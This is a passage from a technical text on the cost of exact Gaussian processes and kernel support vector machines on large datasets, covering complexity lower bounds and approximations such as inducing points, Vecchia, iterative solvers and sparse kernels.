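| 10⁴ | 0.8 GB | 3.3×10¹¹ | 0.03 seconds | 10⁸ |
| 10⁵ | 80 GB | 3.3×10¹⁴ | 33 seconds | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 8 TB | 3.3×10¹⁷ | 9 hours | 10¹² |
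| 10⁹ | 8 exabytes | 3.3×10²⁶ | a million years | 10¹⁸ |

These times are for one factorisation, but fitting the hyperparameters takes many. Changing the length scale changes every off-diagonal entry of K, so the program has to factorise it again. A gradient-based optimiser also needs the inverse of K, which adds 2n³/3 and brings each step to n³ operations. If the user starts the optimiser from 16 points, as Johnson and colleagues recommend, and each start takes 50 steps, the 800 steps take 80 seconds with 10,000 examples, 22 hours with 100,000 and two and a half years with a million.

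Some changes take less computation. If the signal and noise variances grow by the same factor, L only needs rescaling. If only the noise variance changes, the program can reuse one eigendecomposition of K, which takes longer than a Cholesky factorisation but works for every noise level. A new length scale allows neither shortcut, so people often fit the length scale on a subset of the data, as Allison and colleagues did with 3,000 points. Classification takes more computation because Laplace's method needs a new factorisation at every step of its search for the peak of the posterior.

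Memory is usually a tighter limit than time. With 100,000 examples, factorising the kernel matrix once takes half a minute, but the matrix fills the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor. With a million, the factorisation would run overnight, but the matrix needs a hundred such processors. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of the Cholesky method at around 10⁴ examples. That is sensible for repeated factorisations on ordinary hardware, and one good graphics processor raises it towards 10⁵. Larger datasets need methods that don't store the kernel matrix. Rathore and colleagues' solver works on blocks of rows, and they ran it on 331 million taxi records, whose kernel matrix would have taken 0.9 exabytes.

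### A support vector machine

The dual problem of a support vector machine contains the same n-by-n matrix, but the solver never has to hold all of it in memory. The standard program is LIBSVM, by Chih-Chung Chang and Chih-Jen Lin, which scikit-learn's kernel classifier also uses. LIBSVM is a decomposition solver, meaning that it changes only a few multipliers at a time. It changes two, the minimum, because the constraint Σ aᵢyᵢ = 0 prevents one multiplier from changing while the others stay fixed. A short formula gives the best values for the pair. The solver then uses the two matching rows of K to update the scores of all n training examples, and picks the next pair.

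Each step therefore requires about 2n kernel evaluations. The number of steps can't be known in advance, but in practice it tends to grow at least in proportion to n, and it rises with C, so the total time grows at a rate between n² and n³.

The solver uses some kernel rows repeatedly, so LIBSVM keeps recent ones in a cache. The cache is 100 MB by default, and each entry takes 4 bytes. With 100,000 examples, a row takes 0.4 MB and the cache holds about 250 rows. If there are 10,000 support vectors, the solver will spend most of its time recomputing rows it has discarded. A 4 GB cache would hold the rows for all 10,000. Raising the cache limit means changing one setting, and it's the first thing to try when training is slow.

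In the timing comparison from the section on support vector machines, scikit-learn took 1,131 seconds to train 500 machines on nearly 10,000 examples with 10 inputs, or about 2.3 seconds per machine. If training time grows between n² and n³, one machine would take roughly 4 to 38 minutes on 100,000 examples, and 6 hours to 26 days on a million.

Two trial runs can narrow this range. If 10,000 examples take 2 seconds and 20,000 take 11, the time grows 5.5-fold when n doubles, so the exponent is log₂ 5.5, or about 2.5. At that rate, 160,000 examples, three doublings later, should take 11 × 5.5³ ≈ 1,830 seconds, or about half an hour. This forecast will be too low if the kernel rows fit in the cache during the trials but not in the real run. Platt scaling with three-fold cross-validation roughly doubles the time because it trains three more SVMs, each on two thirds of the data.

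### How many support vectors to expect

Prediction with a support vector machine requires computing one kernel value per support vector. There may be few support vectors if the two classes barely overlap, but their number grows in proportion to n when the classes do overlap. Ingo Steinwart proved in 2003 that, for the squared-exponential kernel, the share of training points that become support vectors approaches twice the lowest possible error rate.

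The factor of two arises because each calm hour on the wrong side of the boundary must be balanced by at least one windy hour. Suppose the unavoidable error is 5%, and take 100 nearly identical hours, 95 with enough wind and 5 without. The machine gives all of them a score near +1. The five calm hours are on the wrong side of the boundary, so each has the largest multiplier allowed, C. As data accumulate, the combined pull of such calm hours on the score grows without limit, yet the score has to stay near 1, so the windy hours must cancel that pull. No windy hour can have a multiplier above C either, so cancelling five calm hours takes at least five windy ones. At least 10 of the 100 hours are therefore support vectors, and Steinwart's theorem shows that in the limit the share is no higher than 10%.

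With 5% unavoidable error, one should therefore expect about 10% of the examples to become support vectors, or 100,000 out of a million. Checking a finished solution means evaluating the kernel between all n examples and these 0.1n support vectors, which takes 0.1n² evaluations, or 10¹¹ for a million examples. Any solver that computes the kernel sum term by term thus takes at least quadratic time on overlapping classes.

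The constant depends on the loss. With the squared hinge loss, which some packages offer, the share of training examples kept as support vectors tends to the probability that an example lies where the label is uncertain. If every hour has a 5% chance of the unexpected label, every label is uncertain and the share tends to 100%. If instead a tenth of the hours are equally likely to have either label and the rest are certain, the unavoidable error is still 5%, but the hinge and squared hinge losses both lead to a share of 10%.

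### What a neural network costs

Training a neural network on one example takes about six operations per weight, two for the prediction and four to compute the gradient by backpropagation. With a million weights, one pass over a million examples takes 6×10¹² operations, or 0.6 seconds at the speed assumed above, and a pass over a billion examples takes 10 minutes. The exact Gaussian process would need 9 hours for a million examples and a million years for a billion. Memory has to hold the weights and a small batch of examples, whatever n is. A prediction takes two million operations, however many examples the network was trained on.

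This comparison slightly understates the compute a network needs. Training takes many passes over the data, and people with more data usually train bigger networks, so total compute grows faster than n. A single network also gives no epistemic error bar, and training five to get one takes five times the compute. These corrections amount to factors of ten or a thousand, which are small next to a gap of many orders of magnitude.

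### Whether a better algorithm could remove the cost

The n³ running time is not mathematically necessary. Inverting a matrix or finding its determinant has the same exponent as multiplying two matrices, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying in time n^(2.25+ε), for any ε above zero (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). A computer has checked the proof. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. In a November preprint, OpenAI claims that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent, but a computer has checked only part of that proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

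For a million examples, n^2.25 is 3×10¹³, about 10,000 times less than n³/3. But this leaves out the constant factor, which tends to be enormous for such algorithms. Methods with exponents below 2.4 existed for decades while numerical software kept using the cubic method or, at most, Volker Strassen's from 1969, whose exponent is 2.81. Inverting K faster also doesn't reduce the memory needed to store it.

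*On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt, 2017) gives the best-known reason to doubt that a cleverer method could get below n² by skipping most of the matrix. It shows that a fast enough solver for kernel machines would also solve the close pair problem, which asks whether, given two lists of n binary strings, some string in the first list differs from some string in the second in fewer than t places. Checking every pair takes n² comparisons.

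The reduction trains three support vector machines:

1. Train on the first list alone, with every label +1, and note the minimum that the training objective reaches.
2. Do the same with the second list, with every label −1.
3. Train on both lists together, with the labels as before.

If every string in one list is far from every string in the other, the kernel scores between the lists are practically zero. The joint problem then splits into a separate problem for each list, and its minimum is the sum of their minima. If the lists contain a close pair, the joint minimum differs from that sum. For example, with one string in each list and a kernel score κ between them, the separate minima are ½ and ½, and the joint minimum is 1/(1 − κ). The joint minimum is 1 when κ = 0 and 1.0101 when κ = 0.01. So we could use a support vector machine solver that ran in time n^1.9 to determine whether a close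 pair exists in about the same time.

Kernel ridge regression connects this argument to Gaussian processes. Its weights are (K + λI)⁻¹y, which are also the weights in a Gaussian process's predicted mean when λ is the noise variance. Backurs and colleagues set λ = 0 and every target to 1. The weights then add up to the sum of all entries of K⁻¹, and computing that sum accurately is as hard as finding a close pair. For two inputs with kernel value κ between them, the sum is 2/(1 + κ), so a close pair changes the sum here too.

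The theorem is about solving the problem to very high accuracy. To make one close pair stand out against n² distant ones, the reduction uses a very short length scale, so that each additional position where two points differ divides their kernel score by n¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰ when n = 1,000. A solver has to detect differences of this size, far below what double precision can resolve, while LIBSVM by default stops at a tolerance of 0.001. The theorem therefore concerns algorithms whose running time grows with the number of digits of accuracy. The running time of stochastic gradient descent grows in proportion to a power of 1/error, and Backurs and colleagues say explicitly that it avoids their bound. Methods that exploit simple structure in the data, such as inputs with few effective dimensions, also avoid it. The reduction makes it unlikely that any single algorithm is both fast and highly accurate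 on every dataset.

The same paper has a similar result for neural networks. For a network with u hidden units, computing the gradient over n examples cannot take much less than n × u steps, and training only the top layer to high accuracy takes time almost quadratic in n when u = n. In this worst-case sense, neural networks are no easier to train than kernel machines. They take less computing in practice because people don't train them to such high accuracy, and because the designer fixes u, whereas a kernel machine adds a term to its sum for every new support vector.

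### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

A reduction shows only that one problem is at least as hard as another, so to conclude that kernel machines need quadratic time, Backurs and colleagues also had to assume that the close pair problem does. They derived that assumption from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Trying every setting of v variables takes time proportional to 2^v. Under the standard form of the hypothesis, for any fixed percentage reduction in that exponent, there is a k for which no algorithm achieves the reduction on clauses with at most k variables each. The time needed therefore approaches 2^v as k grows.

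The hypothesis connects to kernel machines in two steps. The first step splits the formula's v variables into two halves and lists all 2^(v/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a string with one place per clause, 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. The formula has a solution exactly when some string from the first list and some string from the second have no 1 in the same place. Such strings are called orthogonal, and finding a pair of them is the orthogonal vectors problem. A method that solved this problem in time n^1.9, where n is the number of strings in each list, would solve satisfiability in time 2^(0.95v).

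The second step flips every bit in the second list. When the number of ones in each string is fixed, the orthogonal pairs are now the ones that differ in the fewest places. For example, 1100 and 0010 are orthogonal, and flipping the second gives 1101, which differs from 1100 in one place. The string 0100 shares a 1 with 1100, and flipping it gives 1011, which differs from 1100 in three places. Running a close-pair solver once for each combination of counts therefore finds orthogonal vectors.

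In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and a computer has checked the proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that both algorithms run in time 2^O(v log log v/√log v) for any fixed clause length. The exponent grows more slowly than v, so the algorithms run faster than the hypothesis allows on large enough formulas.

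The reductions of Backurs and colleagues remain valid because they prove how one problem translates into another, without any assumption about satisfiability. As *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out, a false hypothesis can still have true consequences. A subquadratic, high-accuracy kernel solver would still give subquadratic algorithms for the close pair and orthogonal vectors problems. Whether those problems need quadratic time is an open question.

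Chukhin (2026) writes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which says the problem takes roughly quadratic time, remains open, and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed the problem up. The reduction turns formulas into vectors, so a faster algorithm for formulas does not give a faster one for vectors. For strings with c log n places, the best known algorithm takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)), so its advantage over comparing all pairs shrinks as the strings get longer. Because of the bit-flipping step, if orthogonal vectors take quadratic time, the close pair problem does too.

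The conjecture has lost some of its support, though. Besides the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers had derived it, for longer strings, from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which Fischer (2026) refuted in November in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, with an almost entirely AI-made proof. The one remaining support is a version of the satisfiability hypothesis with no limit on clause length, which Brunner and colleagues note is still open. The translation into strings works for clauses of any length, and Backurs and colleagues' informal statement of their assumption sets no limit either. However, this version supports the conjecture only for longer strings.

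Chukhin also gives some evidence that doesn't depend on any hypothesis, by proving that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need almost n² gates to find orthogonal vectors. Ordinary computers are not restricted to such circuits, so the proof rules out only one natural kind of shortcut. Researchers still build on the conjecture, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (November 2026) assumes it to prove its lower bounds. Several comparable conjectures were disproved within weeks that autumn, so the conjecture's survival so far is weaker evidence for it than it would have been a year earlier.

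The new satisfiability algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic don't make kernel machines faster to train, and they don't speed up satisfiability at any realistic size either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that its algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the size at which Anthropic's algorithm gains an advantage, but the exponent improves very slowly as formulas grow. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a formula with v = 1,000,000 variables would still be 0.97v.

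Even a refutation of the orthogonal vectors conjecture might change little in practice. Another famous conjecture was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n requires quadratic time. Chukhin reports that the algorithm that refuted it in October runs in time n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this reduces the running time by about 1%, before counting any increase in the constant factor.

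## Choosing an approximation for large data

Datasets of more than about 100,000 examples usually need an approximation. Every approximation changes the error bars, so it is best to check first that one is necessary. In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an exact Gaussian process and several approximations on 15,642 examples. The exact model took 7 minutes and reached a negative log likelihood of −3.47 on held-out data. The most popular approximation, inducing points trained in small batches, took almost as long and reached −2.26, which means it assigned a typical held-out value less than a third of the probability density that the exact model did.

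### Inducing points

An inducing-point method summarises the n training examples by the curve's values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points, where m is much smaller than n. Let u be the list of those unknown values, M the m-by-m table of kernel scores among the inducing points, and R the n-by-m table of kernel scores between training inputs and inducing points. We assume a prior mean of zero to keep the formulas short.

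If u were known, the usual formulas would give the curve's values f at the training inputs a mean of RM⁻¹u and a covariance of K − Q, where

Q = R M⁻¹ Rᵀ

Q, the Nyström approximation of K, is the part of K that the inducing points account for. Lin sets out the derivation that Michalis Titsias published in 2009, which approximates the posterior by a distribution of the form p(f|u) q(u). In this distribution, the data influence the curve only through u.

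1. For any choice of q(u), log p(y) is at least the average, under the approximation, of log [p(y|f) p(f|u) p(u) / (p(f|u) q(u))].
2. The factor p(f|u), which contains an n-by-n covariance, cancels. This leaves the average of log p(y|f), minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(u) from p(u).
3. An average squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance. So, for a given u, the average of log p(y|f) is log N(y; RM⁻¹u, σ²I) − tr(K − Q)/2σ². N(y; a, S) stands for the Gaussian density of y with mean a and covariance S, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
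4. The best q(u) is the ordinary posterior for u when each reading measures its entry of RM⁻¹u with only gauge noise added. Putting it back gives the bound

log p(y) ≥ log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − tr(K − Q)/2σ²

The gap between the two sides is the divergence of the approximation from the true posterior. Maximising the bound therefore fits the hyperparameters and also places the inducing points. For a new input x with scores r against the inducing points, the predictions are

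mean(x) = rᵀ (M + RᵀR/σ²)⁻¹ Rᵀy / σ²

variance(x) = k(x, x) − rᵀ [M⁻¹ − (M + RᵀR/σ²)⁻¹] r

The approximation inverts no matrix larger than m by m and uses only the diagonal of K. Building RᵀR takes O(nm²) operations. For n = 1 million examples and m = 1,000 inducing points, that is 10¹² operations, compared with 3.3×10¹⁷ for a Cholesky factorisation of K.

In 2013, James Hensman and colleagues kept the mean and covariance of q(u) as explicit parameters. The bound then becomes a sum over examples minus one divergence term, so a random batch of examples gives an unbiased estimate of it, and a training step takes O(m³) operations regardless of n. *Sparsity by Default* (2026) notes that the same construction handles class labels and counts.

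The drawback is that Q has rank at most m. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of m kernels, one centred on each inducing point, so it cannot follow a curve with more than m independent wiggles. For example, a year of hourly wind readings might be modelled using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 hour. Inducing points an hour apart leave at most 3% of the variance unexplained halfway between two of them, but a year needs 8,760. With 1,024, the points are more than eight hours apart, and the wind in most hours has almost no covariance with the wind at any of them. Training then favours a longer length scale or a higher noise variance, so the model predicts a smooth curve and attributes hourly changes to noise, which is known as oversmoothing.

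The number of inducing points needed depends on the curve and the range of the inputs, and much less on n. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows two datasets of 10,000 readings from the same sum of two waves. When the readings are close together, 20 inducing points are enough, but when they are spread over a long range, 1,024 are too few. The relevant quantity is the effective dimension, the sum of λ/(λ + σ²) over the eigenvalues λ of K, which is roughly the number of independent features of the curve that stand out above the noise. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) proves that slightly more than a fixed multiple of this number is enough, though the multiple in the proof, 384, is far too cautious for practical use. Covering ten length scales in each input takes about 10 points with one input, 1,000 with three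 and 100,000 with five.

The two wind readings show the effect on the error bars. With one inducing point at half past twelve and the noise variance still 0.01, the approximate forecast for that time is 0.84 ± 0.08, relative to the usual 9 metres per second, while the exact forecast was 0.82 ± 0.19. About 22% of the variance of the wind at noon is independent of the wind at half past twelve. Step 4 leaves this out, so the approximation treats the noon reading as more informative than it is. A badly placed inducing point distorts the forecast more. With the single point at three o'clock, the forecast for that time is 2.8 ± 0.6, against an exact −0.01 ± 0.99, because the model can fit the one o'clock reading only with a large value two hours later. Wenger and colleagues note that inducing points far from the data become more likely as the number of inputs grows.

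Refitting the noise variance produces a different error, an overestimate of the noise. The last term of the bound divides the unexplained variance by σ², so a larger σ² makes the penalty smaller. With the inducing point back at half past twelve and the other hyperparameters fixed, the exact marginal likelihood is highest with no noise at all, while the bound is highest at a noise variance of 0.51, which makes the forecast 0.64 ± 0.50. In the experiments of Wenger and colleagues, too, inducing-point training typically produced a larger noise variance than other methods.

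The approximation may be poor if the fitted noise level is well above the known measurement error, or if the average diagonal entry of K − Q is large compared with σ². *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2021) bounds the resulting error using the trace and the largest eigenvalue of K − Q. Careful placement of the inducing points also helps. *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) recommends a sampling scheme that uses the kernel to spread the points out. In *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026), placement rules that used the kernel generally gave better predictive distributions on small and medium datasets than rules that ignored it.

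### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, developed a class of approximations whose error bars include the effect of limited computation. The model forms i weighted sums of the n readings and conditions exactly on those sums alone. Conditioning a Gaussian process on less information cannot reduce its variance, so for fixed hyperparameters the approximate variance is never below the exact one. The difference is the computational uncertainty, which falls to zero as i approaches n.

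If the model uses only the sum of the two wind readings, its standard deviation at half past twelve is 0.19, the same as in the exact model, because the sum contains all the information the readings give about the midpoint. At noon it is 0.45, compared with 0.10 in the exact model, so more computing would narrow the forecast there without any new readings.

The 2024 paper made this fast enough for training on large datasets. The method splits the readings into blocks, forms one sum per block, and learns the weights within each block together with the hyperparameters. On 1,844,352 electricity readings with 512 blocks, training took about four and a half hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with just over five hours for mini-batch training with 1,024 inducing points. The negative log likelihoods were nearly equal, at −2.103 and −2.104, but the 95% intervals of the computation-aware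 model had coverage closer to 95%. On a road dataset of 391,387 examples with two inputs, where a low-rank summary tends to work badly, the negative log likelihood was −0.29 for the computation-aware model and 0.15 for the inducing-point model.

The guarantee against overconfidence holds only for fixed hyperparameters, and fitted hyperparameters can still be wrong. The method also requires Gaussian noise, so it can't model class labels. It can't train on small batches, so with more than a million examples it needs a graphics processor with a lot of memory.

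### Random features and grids

Random features also replace K with a low-rank matrix, but they don't use inducing points. They describe each input by m numbers whose products approximate the kernel. For a stationary kernel, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed in 2007 to draw m random frequencies ωⱼ and phases bⱼ and to use

φⱼ(x) = √(2/m) cos(ωⱼx + bⱼ)

For the squared-exponential kernel, the frequencies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The average of φ(x)·φ(x′) over random draws is exactly k(x, x′), and the error of a single draw shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Lin recommends using a sine and a cosine for each frequency because this variant has a smaller error. With 1,000 frequencies, its typical error for distant pairs is still 0.02, so noon and three o'clock, whose true score is 0.01, could get a value between about −0.03 and 0.06.

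The model is now a linear regression with m weights and takes O(nm²) operations to fit. When n is much larger than m, its error bars are too narrow far from the data. A thousand readings determine the two weights of a straight line precisely, so we know the line even at inputs nobody has measured. The readings determine the cosine weights in the same way, and because cosines don't fade with distance, the error bar stays narrow where it should return to the prior level. Researchers call this variance starvation, and comparing the standard deviation at an input far outside the data with the prior value will reveal it. Random features are therefore a poor choice for the posterior itself, though they are useful inside the sampling method described below.

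Grid interpolation places the inducing points on a regular grid and interpolates between them. It replaces K with WMWᵀ, where W holds a few interpolation weights per training input. A reading at 12:20 on a half-hourly grid gets weights of 1/3 for 12:00 and 2/3 for 12:30. Its score with one o'clock is then 0.79 instead of 0.80, and its variance is 0.95 instead of 1. In practice, smoother interpolation rules reduce both errors. On an evenly spaced grid, M is constant along each diagonal, so the fast Fourier transform can multiply it by a vector in O(m log m) operations. This allows m to be far larger than with ordinary inducing points.

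The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with 100 points per side has 10,000 points for two inputs and 100 million for four. The grid is too coarse if the error bars get narrower halfway between grid points or if refining the grid changes the predictions.

A Gaussian process needs no approximation when the data fill a grid and the kernel is a product of one kernel per axis. If 50 weather stations each report every hour for a year, the axes are place and time, and the 438,000-by-438,000 kernel matrix is a Kronecker product of a 50-by-50 matrix and an 8,760-by-8,760 one. Decomposing the two small matrices gives the exact answer with about 125,000 times fewer operations. Missing readings break this structure, but Lin restores most of the speedup by combining Kronecker products with an iterative solver, on datasets of up to five million examples.

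### Nearest neighbours and the Vecchia approximation

The joint probability of n values is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. A. V. Vecchia's 1988 approximation conditions each value on only the k nearest of those before it. The covariance matrix remains dense, but its inverse becomes sparse, and computing time falls to O(nk³).

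Distant values can still be correlated through a chain of links between neighbours. For example, with hourly wind values, a length scale of 1 hour and k = 1 neighbour, the jagged Matérn kernel (ν = 1/2) gives each link a correlation of 0.37. Three links give 0.37³ = 0.05, exactly the kernel's value at three hours. With the squared-exponential kernel, each link has a correlation of 0.61, so three links give 0.61³ = 0.22, but the kernel's value at three hours is 0.01. Smooth kernels therefore need more neighbours.

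Dodge, Frank and Clark (2026), in *GraphGP*, scaled the method to nearly a billion points on one graphics processor, with the aim of mapping interstellar matter. They order the points so that early ones lie far apart, which lets the processor handle very large batches at once. In a check against the exact Gaussian process on 10,000 simulated points, the ordering affected accuracy much less than the number of neighbours did. When the function changes faster along some inputs than others, the choice of neighbours should take this into account. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes the scaled Vecchia approximation, which uses the fitted length scales to measure distance.

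A prediction from k neighbours uses less data than the exact one, so with the same hyperparameters its error bar is at least as wide. The error bar widens most when the readings are noisy. In the wind tunnel, 16 readings give the true speed to within 0.25 metres per second, five times the error with the 400 neighbours that Allison and colleagues used. If held-out coverage is too high and adding neighbours keeps narrowing the intervals, k is too small. Predicting each new input separately also omits the covariance between forecasts.

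### Iterative solvers and sampled error bars

An iterative solver uses the full kernel matrix but solves the linear system only approximately. The weights v = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y minimise the quadratic ½vᵀ(K + σ²I)v − vᵀy, so a program can start from v = 0 and improve it step by step. It can compute the entries of K as needed and then discard them, which cuts memory from O(n²) to O(n). Each step of conjugate gradients, the standard method, uses the whole matrix and takes O(n²) operations.

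This gives the predicted mean, but the variance formula would need a new solve for every new input. Pathwise conditioning, which James Wilson and colleagues published in 2020, avoids that by sampling whole curves:

1. Draw a random curve g from the prior, using random features, and a random gauge error e for each reading.
2. Solve for the weights w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − g − e), with g taken at the training inputs.
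3. The sampled posterior curve at any x is g(x) + cᵀw, where c holds the kernel scores between x and the training inputs.

For the wind readings, suppose the prior curve g is 0.3 at noon, 0.1 at half past twelve, −0.2 at one o'clock and −1.2 at three o'clock, and the random errors are 0.05 and −0.05. The differences to explain are then 0.65 and 0.75, the weights are 0.31 and 0.56, and the sampled curve is 0.86 at half past twelve. At three o'clock it is −1.12, close to the prior curve because that time is far from the data. The spread of many such curves gives the error bar. With 64 curves, the estimated standard deviation has a random error of about 9%. Each curve takes one solve, regardless of the number of new inputs.

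The difficulty is that the matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. The larger this ratio, the more steps a solver needs. With a million readings crowded within one length scale and a noise variance of 0.01, the ratio is about 10⁸. Conjugate gradients can then need on the order of 10,000 steps, the square root of the ratio, and each step uses 10¹² kernel scores. Ill-conditioning slows methods that use less computation per step, adjusting only a few weights at a time, even more. For two readings one minute apart, adjusting their weights in turn removes only 2% of the remaining error per round and takes 114 rounds to cut it to a tenth, while solving for both weights together takes one step.

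ADASAP, the solver of Rathore and colleagues, applies this to blocks. At each step it picks b random rows, computes how far those b equations are from holding, which takes O(bn) operations, and corrects the b weights jointly. Solving for the corrections exactly would add O(b³) operations, so ADASAP uses a low-rank Nyström approximation of the block. It also uses momentum. For a simpler version with exact block solutions, the paper proves that the components of the solution that matter most near the data converge at a rate that hardly depends on the conditioning. The proof does not cover the approximations in ADASAP.

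The largest test of ADASAP used the 331 million taxi records to predict the duration of New York rides from nine inputs. Each step used a block of 165,000 rows, one two-thousandth of the kernel matrix. ADASAP reached a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.50. The best competing method, a block method from Lin's dissertation without the joint correction, reached 0.52, and ADASAP reached that error 14 hours sooner. Conjugate gradients ran out of memory.

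This run tested only the predicted means. Error bars would have required 64 sampled curves, whose weights alone would fill 85 gigabytes, and each processor had only 48 gigabytes. The evidence on uncertainty comes from six smaller datasets, of 360,000 to 1.84 million examples. ADASAP had the lowest negative log likelihood on all six, though conjugate gradients tied with it on two. On the largest, a record of household electricity use, ADASAP scored −2.35, Lin's method −1.80 and conjugate gradients 2.67.

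Stopping a solver early distorts the error bars mainly at the edges of the data, where weights that are still too small pull predictions towards the prior. Lin shows that stochastic gradient descent soon becomes accurate close to the data, and that it is also accurate far from the data, where the kernel values vanish and predictions correctly return to the prior. Continuing the run shows whether predictions near the edges are still changing.

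The solver also needs hyperparameters. For large datasets, Lin picks ten random training points, fits an exact Gaussian process to the 10,000 examples nearest to each, and averages the fitted hyperparameters.

### Kernels that return exactly zero

The squared-exponential kernel never reaches zero, so K is always full. A compactly supported kernel is exactly zero beyond some distance r₀, which makes K sparse, and sparse linear algebra can then solve the model exactly. Noack and colleagues build on a kernel of this type developed by Holger Wendland. With r₀ = 4 hours, its value is 0.51 for readings one hour apart, 0.06 for readings two hours apart and 0 from four hours on. For a year of hourly readings, each row of K has at most seven non-zero entries out of 8,760. Noack and colleagues also add functions that are non-zero only on chosen patches of the input space, to keep links between distant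 regions that behave alike.

Noack and colleagues' system, gp2Scale, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They compared it with four approximations on 20,000 points of United States topography, using 5,000 test points and ten runs each. For both RMSE and CRPS, lower is better.

| Method | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| gp2Scale, length scale varying with position | 136.3 | 63.8 |
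| gp2Scale, with links between distant patches | 136.1 | 74.6 |
| Vecchia | 150.0 | 78.4 |
| Grid interpolation | 206.3 | 117.3 |
| Inducing points in mini-batches | 266.5 | 148.0 |
| Inducing points combined with nearest neighbours | 236.0 | 175.5 |

Terrain is rough in some places and flat in others, and gp2Scale had a kernel designed for that variation. The table therefore shows the value of a suitable kernel at least as much as that of exactness. Vecchia was hard to outperform on house prices with eight inputs, where the data are sparse and the behaviour varies little from region to region.

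At the largest scale, the system trained on 10 million temperature readings with 1,024 A100 graphics processors. One step of sampling the hyperparameters took 477 seconds, and Noack and colleagues estimate that a full run would take about a week, or 172,000 processor-hours. Sparsity reduces the linear algebra but not the work of building K, because the program has to evaluate the kernel to find out which of K's 10¹⁴ entries are zero. The RMSE was 2.851, against 2.860 for Vecchia and 5.90 for inducing points. The 0.3% lead over Vecchia comes from a single, shortened run with the plain Wendland kernel, without the position-dependent features that helped on the terrain. Noack and colleagues reported no uncertainty score at this size.

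In *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by centring one bump function on each training input, some wide and most narrow, and arranging the bumps in a tree so that the matrices stay sparse. Training takes O(n log² n) operations in their analysis, and their timings are consistent with this up to a million points. Six million points took about three minutes on 16 ordinary processor cores, with 110 gigabytes of memory.

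The method is fast partly because it fits no hyperparameters, but this makes its error bars less reliable. It has as many bumps as readings, so the data determine every bump's weight and the model's own variance contains only noise. The paper therefore adds a term that is zero at the training points and grows between and beyond them, at a rate that the user sets rather than one fitted to data. The tests used known mathematical functions with at most four inputs and almost no noise. In one test, lowering a setting that controls the bumps' width from 4 to 3 cut the normalised CRPS from 0.345 to 0.035. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the predictive variance may be inaccurate and list calibration as future work, so anyone using the method should rescale its error bars on held-out data.

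### Large support vector machines

A kernel support vector machine gets slow on large data because its number of support vectors grows with the data. A feature map fixes the model's size in advance by turning each input into m numbers, called features. The user then trains a linear support vector machine with m weights on these features. A pass through n examples takes O(nm) operations, and a prediction takes O(m). With 2,000 features, a million examples take up 8 gigabytes in single precision, but the program can compute the features batch by batch instead of storing them all.

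The features can be random cosines or Nyström features, M^(−1/2) r(x), where r(x) lists the kernel values between x and m chosen training points. The inner product of two points' Nyström features is the corresponding entry of Q. Platt scaling on held-out scores then works as before.

Far from the data, Nyström features fade to zero, so the score returns to the bias b, as in the exact machine. Random cosine features do not fade, so the score varies around b, typically by about ‖w‖/√m. If ‖w‖ is 90, m is 2,000 and b is 0.8, a remote input can easily score −1.2 or 2.8. Platt scaling with A = −2 and B = 0 turns these scores into probabilities of 8% and 99.6%, neither of which reflects any data. Nyström features are the safer choice when unfamiliar inputs are possible, but a one-class machine or another detector is still needed to identify them.

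### Which method to try first

Software exists for most of these families. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) lists GPyTorch and GPflow in Python for inducing points, and GpGp and laGP in R for Vecchia and local methods. A good check with any of them is to double the setting that controls quality (inducing points, neighbours, grid points or solver steps) and see whether the held-out negative log likelihood still improves. Another is to run the approximation and an exact Gaussian process on the same 10,000 examples, with the same hyperparameters, and compare the standard deviations.

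The sizes in the table are rough.

| Training examples | Inputs and function | Hardware | Start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | Any | One ordinary graphics processor | Exact Gaussian process |
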